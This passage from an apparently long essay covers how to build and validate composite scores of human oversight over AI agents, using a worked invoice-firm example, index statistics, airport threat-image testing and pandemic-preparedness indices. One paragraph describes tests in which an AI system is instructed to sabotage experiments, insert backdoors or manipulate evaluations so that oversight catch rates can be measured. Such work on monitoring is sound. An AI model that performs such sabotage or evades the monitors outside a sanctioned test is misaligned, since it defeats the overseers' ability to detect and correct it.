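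If the three deployments' scores are used as *F*, *R* and *L*, and overseers notice 60% of logged faults in each deployment, then C averts or undoes 41% of its faults, B 30% and A 6%. The geometric mean ranks them in the same order. But if C's overseers notice only 40%, C drops to 27% and B ranks first. The ranking therefore depends on *D* as well as on latency, rollback and logs.

### When the steps depend on one another

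The formula is exact if the firm measures each probability among the faults that reach that step. For example, *R* must be measured on faults that someone noticed but failed to stop. But a firm will probably test its logs, stop button and rollback tool separately and multiply the results, which assumes that the steps are independent.

They often aren't. Faults that are too fast to stop may also be the hardest to reverse. Suppose half of the firm's faults are bad edits to supplier records, with *F* = 0.9 and *R* = 1, and half are instant payments, with *F* = 0.1 and *R* = 0.6. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.8. But the firm stops or reverses all of the noticed bad edits and only 64% of the noticed payments, which is 82% overall rather than 90%. The result falls from 0.486 to 0.443.

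Dependence can also raise the result while hiding a weakness. Suppose the clerks notice 90% of logged faults by day and stop 80% of those in time, but at night they notice only 30% and stop 20% of those. If half the faults occur at night, the firm averts or undoes 50% of all faults, slightly more than the formula gives with average values. But the figure is 78% by day and only 23% at night, and a fraudster who knows the rota can choose to act at night.

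Some causes affect several steps at once. A network failure, for example, could disable both the log and the stop button. Monitoring also helps clerks understand the situation, which Gaube and colleagues consider part of the ability to act. Clerks who watch the agents more closely may therefore notice more faults and also stop them faster. If so, the formula understates the benefit of better monitoring.

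The formula also leaves out faults that outsiders report. If suppliers point out 20% of the faults that the clerks miss, too late to stop them but with the same 80% chance of reversing them, the result rises from 0.486 to 0.56. Like P(*T* ≤ *W*), the formula does not account for false alarms, and it counts a €50 error the same as a €50,000 one.

### Weights and actual influence

When a regulator ranks hundreds of deployments by a weighted average, an indicator with a third of the weight usually doesn't account for a third of the differences between deployments, although readers will assume it does.

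Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's real influence with the correlation ratio, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. For an index *y* and an indicator *x*ᵢ, it is

*S*ᵢ = V[E(*y* | *x*ᵢ)] / V(*y*)

E(*y* | *x*ᵢ) is the average index score among deployments with a given value of *x*ᵢ, and V is the variance. *S*ᵢ is therefore the share by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if *x*ᵢ were held fixed. If the relationship between the indicator and the index is linear, *S*ᵢ equals their squared correlation. The *S*ᵢ values can add up to more than 1 because correlated indicators share influence.

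In their example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, the ratio is 0.78 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. Standardising the scores removes that imbalance, but correlation can create another. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, each has a ratio of 0.66, while publications have 0.23. The same would happen with oversight scores if fast stops and good logs were correlated and rollback was unrelated to both. Rollback would have a third of the weight but much less influence than the other two.

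Paruolo and colleagues examined six existing indices. Becker, Saisana and colleagues extended the method in *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (2017) and applied it to three more. The table gives some of their results, with each ratio as a share of the total for its index.

| Index | Component | Weight | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Teacher–student ratio | 20% | 9% |
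| Human Development Index, 2009 | School enrolment | 11% | 25% |
| | GDP per person | 33% | 26% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 59% |
| | Sustainable world | 29% | 6% |
| Resource Governance Index | Reporting practices | 40% | 30% |
| | Safeguards and quality controls | 20% | 28% |
| Good Country Index | International peace and security | 14% | 2% |
| Water Retention Index | Slope of the land | 20% | 31% |
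| | Percolation to groundwater | 20% | 10% |

The mismatch isn't universal. The three parts of the 2010 Human Development Index had equal weights and nearly equal influence.

Changing the weights may not help when the components correlate. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give the intended influence in five of their indices, and four of those needed at least one negative weight. For the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly countries manage oil, gas and minerals, Becker and colleagues arrived at weights of 1.30 for reporting practices and −0.46 for safeguards, so a country would lose points for better safeguards. The Water Retention Index was easier to fix because its components were only weakly correlated. Positive weights between 0.10 and 0.29 gave all five components the same influence.

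A firm can use a proxy's weight to work out how much a better log would raise its score. Someone comparing deployments needs each proxy's influence to understand why the scores differ. Neither figure measures how much a proxy helps stop faults. Adjusting the weights until the influence figures look right would make the weights depend on the sample, and Becker and colleagues advise against applying such weights blindly. A regulator could instead keep its stated weights and publish the influence figures beside them.

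### Testing the choices

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a ranking depends on the choices used to produce it. The analyst recalculates the scores many times with different scales, weights and rules, and records how the ranks change.

The OECD handbook does this for 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, which measures how well countries create and use technology. The simulation varied the normalisation, the weighting method, the expert who supplied the weights and the aggregation rule, and sometimes left out an indicator. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original ranks. With equal weights, South Korea ranked fifth under an arithmetic mean and sixteenth under a geometric one. The handbook then applies the correlation ratio to the analysts' choices. On its own, the aggregation rule explained about 25% of the variation in the average shift, omitting an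 indicator 15% and the weighting method 4%. Normalisation explained almost nothing. Weights mattered much more in combination with other choices.

The choice of rule doesn't always matter this much. *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19* ranked countries using arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and the rankings correlated at 0.95 or more. Different rules tend to give similar results for units that score about equally well on every measure, and different results for units with uneven scores, such as deployment A.

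The three deployments are simple enough to check every possible set of weights. If all sets are equally likely, the deployments come first this often:

| Rule | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Weighted geometric mean | 24% | 19% | 57% |
| Minimum (no weights) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the proxies are combined using a mean, C usually ranks first, though A does if rollback has enough weight. Until we choose a rule for combining them, we can conclude very little. The percentages aren't probabilities that a deployment has the best oversight, since we have no reason to think that all weights are equally plausible. A ranking can stay the same in every test of this kind and still be wrong because all the versions leave out *D*.

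Some recent AI measures build in such checks. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for the governance of robots and other embodied agents, has 22 weights that its designers haven't calibrated against data. It recommends ranking systems under at least three sets of weights and flagging any reversals. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) lets users switch between average and worst-case scores for AI models and set the weight of capability against safety. These controls make the choices visible, but they also let a vendor quote the setting that makes its model look best.

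### Existing oversight scores

Several proposals combine measures of human oversight, but none is validated. Varyon's *Mandate* (2026), a vendor's specification, multiplies five factors: whether overrides work, how fast they are compared with the time until harm becomes irreversible, how much of a chain of agents the overseer can see, the overseer's attention, and the accuracy of escalations. If any factor is zero, the score is zero. In its worked example, a customer service agent with factors of 0.95, 0.93, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.88 scores 42 out of 100, which counts as high risk.

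Multiplication makes sense for successive probabilities, but some of these factors aren't probabilities. The attention factor, for example, is 1 / (1 + complacency score). The total also depends on how finely the designer divides the process. Varyon notes that a system scoring 80 on all five factors gets 32.8, and with a sixth factor at 80 it would get about 26. Rollback has no term of its own, so it can't make up for a slow stop the way it does in the process formula.

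Cohesion uses a weighted sum of seven dimensions, with weights ranging from 11% for the ability to override to 18% for the integrity of escalation. A deployment passes only if every dimension clears its threshold. Noureddine also proposes minimum scores, so that high scores elsewhere can't offset weaknesses in how an organisation arranges oversight. Minimum scores are a reasonable response to deployments like A, but there still needs to be evidence that crossing the thresholds makes a difference.

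The similarly named Agentic Oversight Index in *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) instead rates personal AI agents by the value they deliver, minus a penalty for the human oversight they require. Other things being equal, more oversight lowers the score.

### One number or a profile

The alternative to a score is the kind of profile suggested earlier, with a line for each measure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of oversight should measure detection, intervention quality, time, cognitive load and how well recovery works, so the profile might include these.

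Besides giving a buyer a pass mark, a single number gives a board something to track from year to year. *An African perspective on the Water-Energy-Food nexus* defends an index as an entry point into analysis rather than an end in itself. People who receive only a profile may also combine its results in their heads, using weights that nobody can inspect.

A single score can be useless for deciding what to fix, though. The invoice firm scored 0.486 with *L* = 0.9, *D* = 0.6, *F* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.8. A second firm with *L* = 0.9, *D* = 0.9, *F* = 0.2 and *R* = 0.5 gets the same score. Perfect noticing would raise the invoice firm to 0.81 but the second firm only to 0.54. Perfect rollback would raise the second firm to 0.81 but the invoice firm only to 0.54. A regulator that knew only the shared score might prescribe the same training for both firms.

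In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in decisions about when to interrupt an AI agent. Many oversight systems intervene when the predicted risk of failure passes a threshold, but two situations with equal risk can differ in whether intervening helps. When they trained a predictor on the benefit of intervening instead of the chance of failure, the average loss compared with the best available decision fell from 0.51 to 0.09 in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, so predicted risk alone is sometimes good enough.

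A profile of separate metrics can also mislead, because a long list can look thorough while omitting the figure that matters most. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate metrics on how far AI automates their research, including some on oversight or human intervention. None of these metrics covers whether staff understand the work, and neither company has proposed a threshold at which a metric would trigger limits.

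On balance, a profile of the separate measures should come before a combined score, especially when one measure tends to improve as another worsens. Becker and colleagues cite a review of the Sustainable Society Index which concluded that negatively correlated indicators should be shown on a scoreboard rather than averaged. For the invoice firm, the profile would list *L*, *D*, *F* and *R* for each kind of fault, with the false-alarm rate and the number of tests behind each figure. The firm could add the result of the process formula as a summary if it has measured *D*.

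The summary also needs a margin of error. If the firm estimated *D* = 0.6 from 50 planted faults that all reached the log, the 95% margin is about ±0.14. Even if the other three values were exactly right, the 95% range around the firm's score of 0.486 would run from about 0.38 to 0.60.

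## Testing whether a score is valid

A margin of error shows how precisely a firm has measured its score, but not whether deployments with high scores stop more faults than those with low scores. Several tests can provide evidence on that question, but they suit different kinds of indicator, and a failure on each would refute a different claim.

| Test | Indicators it suits | Claim that a failure would refute |
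|---|---|---|
| Content coverage | Both, but essential for formative | The score covers oversight capacity |
| Repeated measurement | Both | The figures are precise enough to compare |
| Collinearity | Formative | The data can show what each input contributes |
| Cronbach's alpha | Reflective | The indicators are consistent readings of one thing |
| Tetrad test | Reflective, or a mixture | The assumed pattern of causes and effects explains the correlations |
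| Criterion validity | Both | The score predicts whether overseers stop faults |
| Invariance | Reflective; formative only with drill results | A given score means the same in every sector and year |

The first few tests take little effort and can show that a score is invalid before anyone runs a drill. Kruasom recommends that researchers specify what evidence would challenge their model, instead of collecting statistics that appear to support it.

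### Content coverage

An evaluator can check a score's coverage by imagining a failure in each of the five preconditions that Gaube and colleagues list, and asking whether the score would fall. If the invoice firm's score combines log quality, halt speed and rollback, the evaluator would ask whether each failure would lower at least one of those three components.

| Precondition | Imagined failure | Does the score fall? |
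|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Logs arrive the next morning | Yes |
| Information detection | A redesigned screen hides changed account numbers | No |
| Information interpretation | New clerks don't know the suppliers | No |
| Oversight capability | Nobody on the night shift may halt payments | No |
| Intervention feasibility | The bank stops holding payments for 24 hours | Yes |

The score misses three of the five failures, so the firm shouldn't call it a measure of oversight capacity. Adding the number of overseers to the score would not necessarily improve it. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system and found that having two people formally share oversight risked diffusing responsibility.

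Muñoz (2025), in *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*, calls content validity mandatory for formative measures and merely useful for reflective ones. Formative measures need it because nothing else in the index makes up for a missing cause. A set of full drills, by contrast, could register all five failures without a separate indicator for each.

### Collinearity and Cronbach's alpha

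Inputs are collinear when they rise and fall together so closely that the data can't separate their effects. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of one input's variance that the other inputs explain. If the same software controls halts and rollbacks, their speeds might correlate at 0.9. With no other correlated inputs, the VIF is 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3. An analyst with 200 deployments would then estimate the effect of halt speed about as precisely as with 38 deployments and uncorrelated inputs.

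This doesn't make either input invalid. If the weights are fixed in advance, collinearity causes no estimation problem, but the score counts one piece of software twice. An analyst could avoid that and keep both inputs by combining them into one measure of control speed.

Cronbach's alpha is the most common measure of whether indicators agree with one another. For *k* standardised indicators with an average correlation of *r̄*,

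*α* = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*)

Alpha doesn't show whether a formative index is valid. Three uncorrelated inputs, say log quality, rollback and staff expertise, have an alpha of 0 even if together they determine every drill result. Seven log measures that correlate at 0.5 have an alpha of 0.88 even if nobody has the authority to halt a payment. A designer who tries to raise alpha will tend to add near-duplicates and drop inputs that add distinct information.

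Formative inputs still need to be reliable, meaning that measuring them again gives the same answer. Muñoz groups test–retest and inter-rater checks with alpha as tools for reflective constructs, which seems too strict. If two auditors time the same log and one gets 2 minutes while the other gets 40, the index is unreliable whether its inputs cause the construct or are caused by it. Even perfect agreement between the auditors, however, would not show that the index is valid.

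### The tetrad test

Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, used a test of the equality of correlation products described earlier to distinguish causes from effects. Suppose an industry body runs four kinds of drill at each deployment: changed bank details, duplicate invoices, inflated prices and goods that never arrived. If one capacity drives all four results, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, then

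- *r*₁₂*r*₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- *r*₁₃*r*₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- *r*₁₄*r*₂₃ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

A tetrad is the difference between two of these products, and here every tetrad is zero. Only two of the three tetrads are independent, because if any two are zero, the third must be zero too.

Suppose the same person designed the first two drills and left the same giveaway in both, which raises *r*₁₂ from 0.56 to 0.70. The first product becomes 0.210 and differs from the others by 0.042. With 200 deployments and normally distributed results, the standard error of that difference is about 0.04, so the test would usually miss the flaw.

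Passing the test is also weak evidence because some wrong models pass it. Gamst-Klaussen, Gudex and Olsen (2018), in *Exploring the causal and effect nature of EQ-5D dimensions*, explain that four indicators give the same three zero tetrads whether all four are effects or three are effects and one is a cause. The body could therefore mislabel log quality as an effect, group it with three drill results, and pass. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) shows that three indicators of one latent variable and one of another also pass, however the two latent variables are related. The test can reject a model that treats all four indicators as effects when two of them are causes, because then only one tetrad has to be zero.

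Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues applied the test to a five-question health questionnaire answered by 7,933 people. Treating all five answers as effects of health-related quality of life gave a chi-square of 1,500 on 15 degrees of freedom. Treating pain, anxiety and mobility as causes, and self-care and usual activities as effects, gave 106 on 3 degrees of freedom. The second model fit much better, but the test still rejected it decisively, as tests on very large samples often do. The researchers also caution that a rejection shows that the model is misspecified, not necessarily that the indicators are causes.

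The classical test also assumes linear relationships, but catch rates can't keep rising linearly as they approach 100%. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) extends the tetrad constraint to some nonlinear models. The test can't reject a model that contains only formative inputs, because causes can be correlated in any way.

### Seeded faults and the airport precedent

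The most important test of a score is whether it predicts a separately measured outcome that people care about. Airports have long obtained such a measure for baggage screeners through threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether the system added it. The system records each hit or miss.

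Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 projection events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 100 events per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7 if the average hit rate was below 90%. When almost all screeners detect almost every threat image, their scores are too similar to distinguish good screeners from mediocre ones.

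They found that reliability grew with the number of events as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*₁, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*r*₂ = *k r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

If 100 events give a reliability of 0.7, 10 events would give only 0.19, and reaching 0.9 would take about 386 events. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when results have consequences for individuals. The invoice firm therefore shouldn't discipline a clerk based on a score from only ten seeded faults.

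If each of the six clerks reviews 200 payments a day and 1% of them contain seeded faults, each clerk will receive 100 seeded faults in 50 working days. To measure the whole team, the firm can pool the results and reach 100 faults in less than two weeks. The firm also needs a safeguard that blocks any seeded payment a clerk approves, and it should plant unusual but correct payments to measure false alarms.

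The airport study then compared the planted images with a harder test, in which auditors recruited by the airport covertly tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. In total, 474 of the screeners faced 1,184 covert tests between them. Screeners' performance on the planted images predicted their results on the covert tests. Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a study that found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another. Planted faults can evidently be a valid measure, but payment review differs enough from X-ray screening that a firm should check its own planted faults against full drills.

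### When reviewers recognise a test

Planted faults need to look real. In a survey that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged that about a third of the projected images contained artifacts and looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method.

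If clerks recognise a share *q* of the seeded faults as tests and always catch those, and they catch a share *h* of the rest, then

measured hit rate = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *h*

With *q* at one third and *h* at 40%, the firm would record 60%. It can check for this problem by showing clerks a mix of seeded faults and real ones that audits found, and asking which were planted. If they can tell, the seeded faults need to be more realistic.

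Seeding also raises the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people look harder when errors are more common (the prevalence effect). Airports count this as a benefit. The invoice firm can too, but its measured catch rate applies only while the seeding continues.

Rare and unfamiliar faults are harder to test for, because the firm can plant only faults that somebody has thought of. A high catch rate for altered bank details is weak evidence that the clerks would catch a type of fault they have never seen. The firm could ask an outsider who hasn't seen its usual tests to design some of the faults, and could report those results separately.

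### Halt and restore drills

Planting an erroneous payment tests whether a clerk notices and blocks that one error. An unannounced drill can also test everything that should happen next, much as a covert test of a security checkpoint involves the whole checkpoint, not just the screen.

In a halt drill, an outsider plants a fault that overseers can contain only by stopping agents, and observers record intervention latency. As in the harder version of the proof drill, overseers should start from a symptom. OpenAI's automatic stop failed during the September 2026 incident, and a drill might have exposed that weakness sooner.

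In a restore drill, the outsider alters a set of dummy supplier records while other staff keep making legitimate changes. The overseers have to find and reverse the alterations without losing the legitimate work. Both kinds of drill should happen at random times, including nights and Friday evenings. The firm also needs someone who can end a drill that starts to cause harm, and it needs to decide in advance how to count drills that end early.

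The firm must not use the same results to build and test the score. For example, if it uses faults seeded in spring to calculate *D*, the share of logged faults that overseers notice, it should test the score on different faults in summer.

### Detection rates and defect rates

Chan and colleagues propose two metrics that could serve as further criteria for companies that use AI in research. The first is a detection rate from controlled tests. A company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate evaluation results, and records the percentage of these actions that its oversight systems catch, both overall and for each type of task. The tests require a sandbox that mirrors real work and software that logs every attempt and every detection.

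The company knows how many attempts there were, so it can work out how many its oversight missed, which it can't do from ordinary incident counts. But the sandbox makes the test less realistic, and an AI system instructed to cheat may behave differently from one that cheats unprompted. The detection rate also includes attempts that automated monitors caught, so to learn what human reviewers contribute, the company could run the same attempts with and without them.

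The second metric is the share of AI outputs that have defects, broken down by how much oversight they received. For a random sample of outputs, the company records what kind of review each had, how serious any defects were, and whether they were found during review, before release or after release. A company with high oversight capacity could still do badly on this metric if it neglected to review its outputs.

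Chan and colleagues warn that companies can define defects and reviews differently, and that some defects escape every check. Comparisons within a company can also mislead, because reviewers usually spend most time on the riskiest work. Suppose the invoice firm gives 200 unusual payments a detailed review and 800 routine ones a quick glance. If 20% of the unusual payments are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, 10% remain wrong. If 5% of the routine payments are wrong and reviewers catch none of the errors, 5% remain wrong. Detailed review would appear to double the defect rate. The firm can avoid this misleading comparison by choosing at random which payments get a detailed review, and then auditing both groups equally thoroughly.

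### Whether a score means the same thing everywhere

A score could predict drill results among banks and still be useless for comparing banks with hospitals. Such comparisons require measurement invariance to be fair, and a recent audit shows how much can go wrong without it.

Many studies of Chinese companies use an index of digital transformation based on word counts in annual reports. Xu and Hernández-Perlines (2026), in *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant*, examined 46,799 yearly observations of 5,267 listed firms from 2011 to 2024. They treated the index's six components as effects of one latent variable and asked three increasingly demanding questions:

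- *Configural invariance*: do the components have the same broad structure in each group?
- *Metric invariance*: does a one-unit change in the latent variable move each component by the same amount in each group?
- *Scalar invariance*: do firms with the same level of the latent variable have the same expected component scores in each group?

Comparing average levels requires all three. When only a few components fail, an analyst can sometimes let those differ between groups and hold the rest equal, which is called partial invariance.

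This repair worked fairly well for state-owned and private firms. The raw index put private firms 0.146 standard deviations ahead, while the partial model put them 0.121 ahead, so the raw comparison overstated the gap by about a fifth.

The comparison between industries was less stable. On the raw index, manufacturers were 0.06 standard deviations ahead of other firms, but in the partial model they were 0.13 behind. One component, support from the digital environment, explains the reversal. Manufacturers scored 0.785 higher on it, which added 0.131 to their average across the six components, while the other five together subtracted 0.068. The reversal also appeared when Xu and Hernández-Perlines chose their model on a random half of the firms and tested it, unchanged, on the other half.

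The scores could not be compared over time. Scalar invariance held only if four of the six components could shift between 2011–2017 and 2018–2024, which left two components to fix the scale. Three of the fifteen possible pairs gave an acceptable fit, but they implied increases in digital transformation of 0.21, 0.90 and 1.76 standard deviations, so we can't tell from these data how much it increased.

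Xu and Hernández-Perlines don't claim that the six components are effects of one variable. Their tetrads, which are differences between products of two correlations, averaged only 0.02. They rightly decline to treat this as support for a reflective reading, because the components correlate at only 0.26 on average. A typical product is therefore about 0.07, and the differences could hardly be large. If the index is a composite, the latent model isn't automatically correct, and the sign of the industry gap depends on how the components are combined.

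An oversight score could go wrong in the same way. If regulators make banks keep excellent logs, a score that weights its inputs equally might rank banks above hospitals because of logs alone, even if hospitals did slightly better in drills. With formative inputs, a fair comparison requires each input to have the same effect on drill results in every sector, which an analyst can check only by running the drills. Comparing years requires a reserve of equally difficult drills that overseers haven't seen, and the audit suggests that two are too few.

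### Few firms and few incidents

The index audit had thousands of firms, but an industry body might have only 20 deployments. If their scores correlate with drill results at 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.66, so the score could be useless or very good.

Deployments in the same firm also resemble one another, because they share managers, software and sometimes overseers. If each firm contributes *m* deployments that correlate at *ρ*, the effective sample size is

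*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Sixty deployments from six firms provide about as much information as 21 independent ones if *ρ* is 0.2, and about as much as 7 if it is 0.9. A *ρ* of 0.9 is plausible, because lasting differences between firms accounted for 92% of the variance in one component in Xu and Hernández-Perlines's data, though only 18% in another.

Small samples cause the most problems for elaborate statistical tests. In *Bootstrapping a Test Statistic for Vanishing Tetrads*, Bollen and Ting (1998) found in simulations that their test statistic deviated more from its theoretical distribution with smaller samples and more tetrads. They developed a bootstrap version that approximates the right distribution by resampling the data many times. This makes the test more accurate, but resampling doesn't add information to a small sample.

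Real incidents are the most convincing criterion for testing a score, but the least practical. Suppose 4% of low-scoring deployments have a serious incident each year, compared with 2% of high-scoring ones. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,140 deployment-years in each group. If low-scoring deployments failed 40% of their drills and high-scoring ones failed 20%, about 80 independent drills in each group would give the same chance of detecting the difference. A pandemic can test a preparedness index in many countries at once, but AI deployments probably won't all face the same serious fault in the same month.

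A single firm can still learn something from an internal experiment. For instance, it could give the night shift a better log in randomly chosen weeks and compare the catch rates in those weeks with the rest.

### A minimal validation plan

The process formula predicts that the invoice firm's overseers will avert or undo 48.6% of faults. The firm could test this with 50 unannounced drills, about one a week for a year, half of them at night. The faults should be new to the overseers, but their mix should match the one assumed in calculating the score.

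| Step | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|
| Imagine a failure in each of the five preconditions | Any of the failures leaves the score unchanged |
| Have two people calculate the score independently from the same records | Their results differ by more than 0.05 |
| Ask clerks which of a mixed set of faults were seeded | They are right more than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50% |
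| Run the 50 drills | Overseers avert or undo fewer than 16 faults, or more than 33 |
| Compare the 25 day drills with the 25 night drills | The number of successes differs by more than 7 |

The range of 16 to 33 allows for chance in the drills and for the uncertainty in *D*, which the firm estimated from only 50 seeded faults. The range is so wide that if the overseers averted or undid only 30% of faults, the drills would reveal the problem only a little more than half the time. A large gap between day and night would be a reason not to publish one figure for both, even if the total were close to the prediction.

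An industry body that ranks deployments should also check whether the score predicts drill results better than a simple measure, such as reviewer hours per 1,000 payments. It should run this check at firms whose data it didn't use to set the score's weights. If the simple measure predicts the results just as well, the score isn't worth producing.

The firm should give its auditor the plan before the first drill, along with a commitment to withdraw the score and report the separate measures if the score fails the test. Otherwise, a manager who sees 14 successes in 50 drills could decide that 14 was close enough.

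## Pandemic preparedness, business regulation and governance: indices that were contested or manipulated

Oversight scores are too new for anyone to know how they fail in use, but some indices of government capacity have a longer record. The COVID-19 pandemic tested the Global Health Security Index within months of its publication. World Bank staff altered data in Doing Business, a ranking of business regulation. Critics of the Worldwide Governance Indicators argued that its six scores all measure the same thing under different names.

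### The best-prepared countries reported more deaths

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, around the time the COVID-19 virus began to circulate. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, using published information to answer 140 questions about each country. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman point out in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2021) that by June 2020 both were among the worst-hit countries, while New Zealand and Vietnam were doing better than the index suggested.

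Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher index scores, meaning better rated preparedness, tended to report more deaths per million (correlation 0.31). In a regression covering deaths up to 1 July 2020, the index was not a significant predictor, but each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. The index also poorly predicted how soon a country found its first case, which depended much more on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China.

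Some of these results came too early in the pandemic. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed 20 European countries. The correlation between index scores and deaths per head was +0.52 in mid-2020, had disappeared by the end of that year, and was −0.71 by the end of 2021. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. The index still added little, because income per head predicted excess mortality just as well.

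### How good monitoring makes a country look worse

A COVID-19 death enters the statistics only if someone identifies the cause and reports it, which happens more often in well-prepared countries. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared reported figures with modelled estimates of the true totals. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had recorded 28% of their infections and 75% of their COVID-19 deaths, compared with 0.45% and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa.

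This is detection bias: the capacity under test also affects how much of the outcome anyone sees.

reported rate = true rate × share recorded

The 2024 analysis compared countries 100 days after each one's first case, holding income constant. Countries with a 10% higher index score had 0.86 times the estimated infection rate, but they recorded 1.09 times as large a share of their infections. Multiplying these ratios gives 0.94, so more than half of the difference in infection rates disappears from the reported figures. The analysis found a ratio of 0.95 for reported cases, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

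The bias can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose the invoice firm improves its oversight, so that 30% fewer wrong payments go through, and the share of these that it later discovers and records rises from 50% to 80%. Its recorded errors change by a factor of 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12, so it reports 12% more errors although it makes fewer. A regulator who ranked firms by their incident reports would lower this firm's rank and raise the rank of a firm that stopped reading its logs.

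Rose, Paterra and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, rejected reported cases and deaths as outcomes because the ability to count them is part of a country's capacity. Studies of oversight can avoid this problem by seeding faults, because the tester then knows how many there are. Without seeded faults, the same outside auditor could examine a random sample of payments at every firm.

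### Adjusting for age and missing deaths

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both under-reporting and age in 183 countries. To deal with under-reporting, they used estimates of excess mortality, the number of deaths above what normal conditions would have produced, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected from its age structure:

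comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ*u*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the US death rate from COVID-19 in age group *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country.

The correlation between index scores and excess mortality was +0.11 before the age adjustment. After it, the correlation was negative (−0.39), as one would expect if preparedness saves lives. With income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

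A regulator could adjust oversight outcomes in the same way. Suppose that at a reference firm, 1% of foreign payments and 0.1% of domestic ones go wrong. At those rates, the expected number of errors is 19 for a firm with 1,000 foreign and 9,000 domestic payments, and 10 for a firm with 10,000 domestic payments. If audits find 15 errors at the first firm and 12 at the second, the first has more errors but a lower, and therefore better, ratio of errors found to errors expected (0.79 against 1.2).

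The relationship found for the index disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates with those of the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*. For countries scoring below 40, IHME generally estimates two to three times as many excess deaths as the WHO does, and these countries rarely have reliable records of causes of death. The 2023 paper suggests that the other two sources rely more on reported deaths, which would reintroduce detection bias. That is plausible, but the result still depends on which estimates are used. Three of the paper's authors also work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index.

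Other studies disagree too. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19 Response Capacities*, a scoping review, covers 12 studies of mortality. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths, three linked them to fewer, and three found no association. (One study appears in two of these groups.)

Geography explains some of the confusion. Among 145 non-island jurisdictions, index scores correlated at −0.53 with age-standardised excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Among 49 islands, the correlation was only −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. Islands scored slightly lower on the index but had far fewer excess deaths, probably because many of them could close their borders. Being able to do so added little to a country's score, and one indicator gave higher scores to countries that had not restricted trade or travel because of disease.

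A 24-hour hold on payments at the invoice firm would work rather like a closed border, because it would protect the firm even if its clerks were slow. An evaluator should therefore check whether an oversight score predicts drill results both among firms with such a barrier and among firms without one.

### Preparedness or good government?

The parts of the index that best predicted deaths had little to do with disease. In the 2023 analysis, the "risk environment" category, which covers political, social and economic conditions, correlated with the mortality ratio at −0.59, compared with −0.26 for the category on detecting outbreaks and −0.29 for the one on health systems. A single item within the risk environment category, government effectiveness, correlated at −0.60, more strongly than the whole index.

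As with well-run firms, the index may predict deaths mainly because it reflects the general quality of a government. A health minister who bought laboratory equipment because of the overall correlation might therefore prevent fewer deaths than expected.

Rose and colleagues, several of whom work for the organisations behind the index, describe it as an inventory of what a country could use in an emergency. They say it cannot predict whether leaders will use those resources, just as a survey of fire alarms would not show whether people leave the building when an alarm rings. The United States, for example, ranked first on the index but 41st of 57 high-income countries on the mortality ratio.

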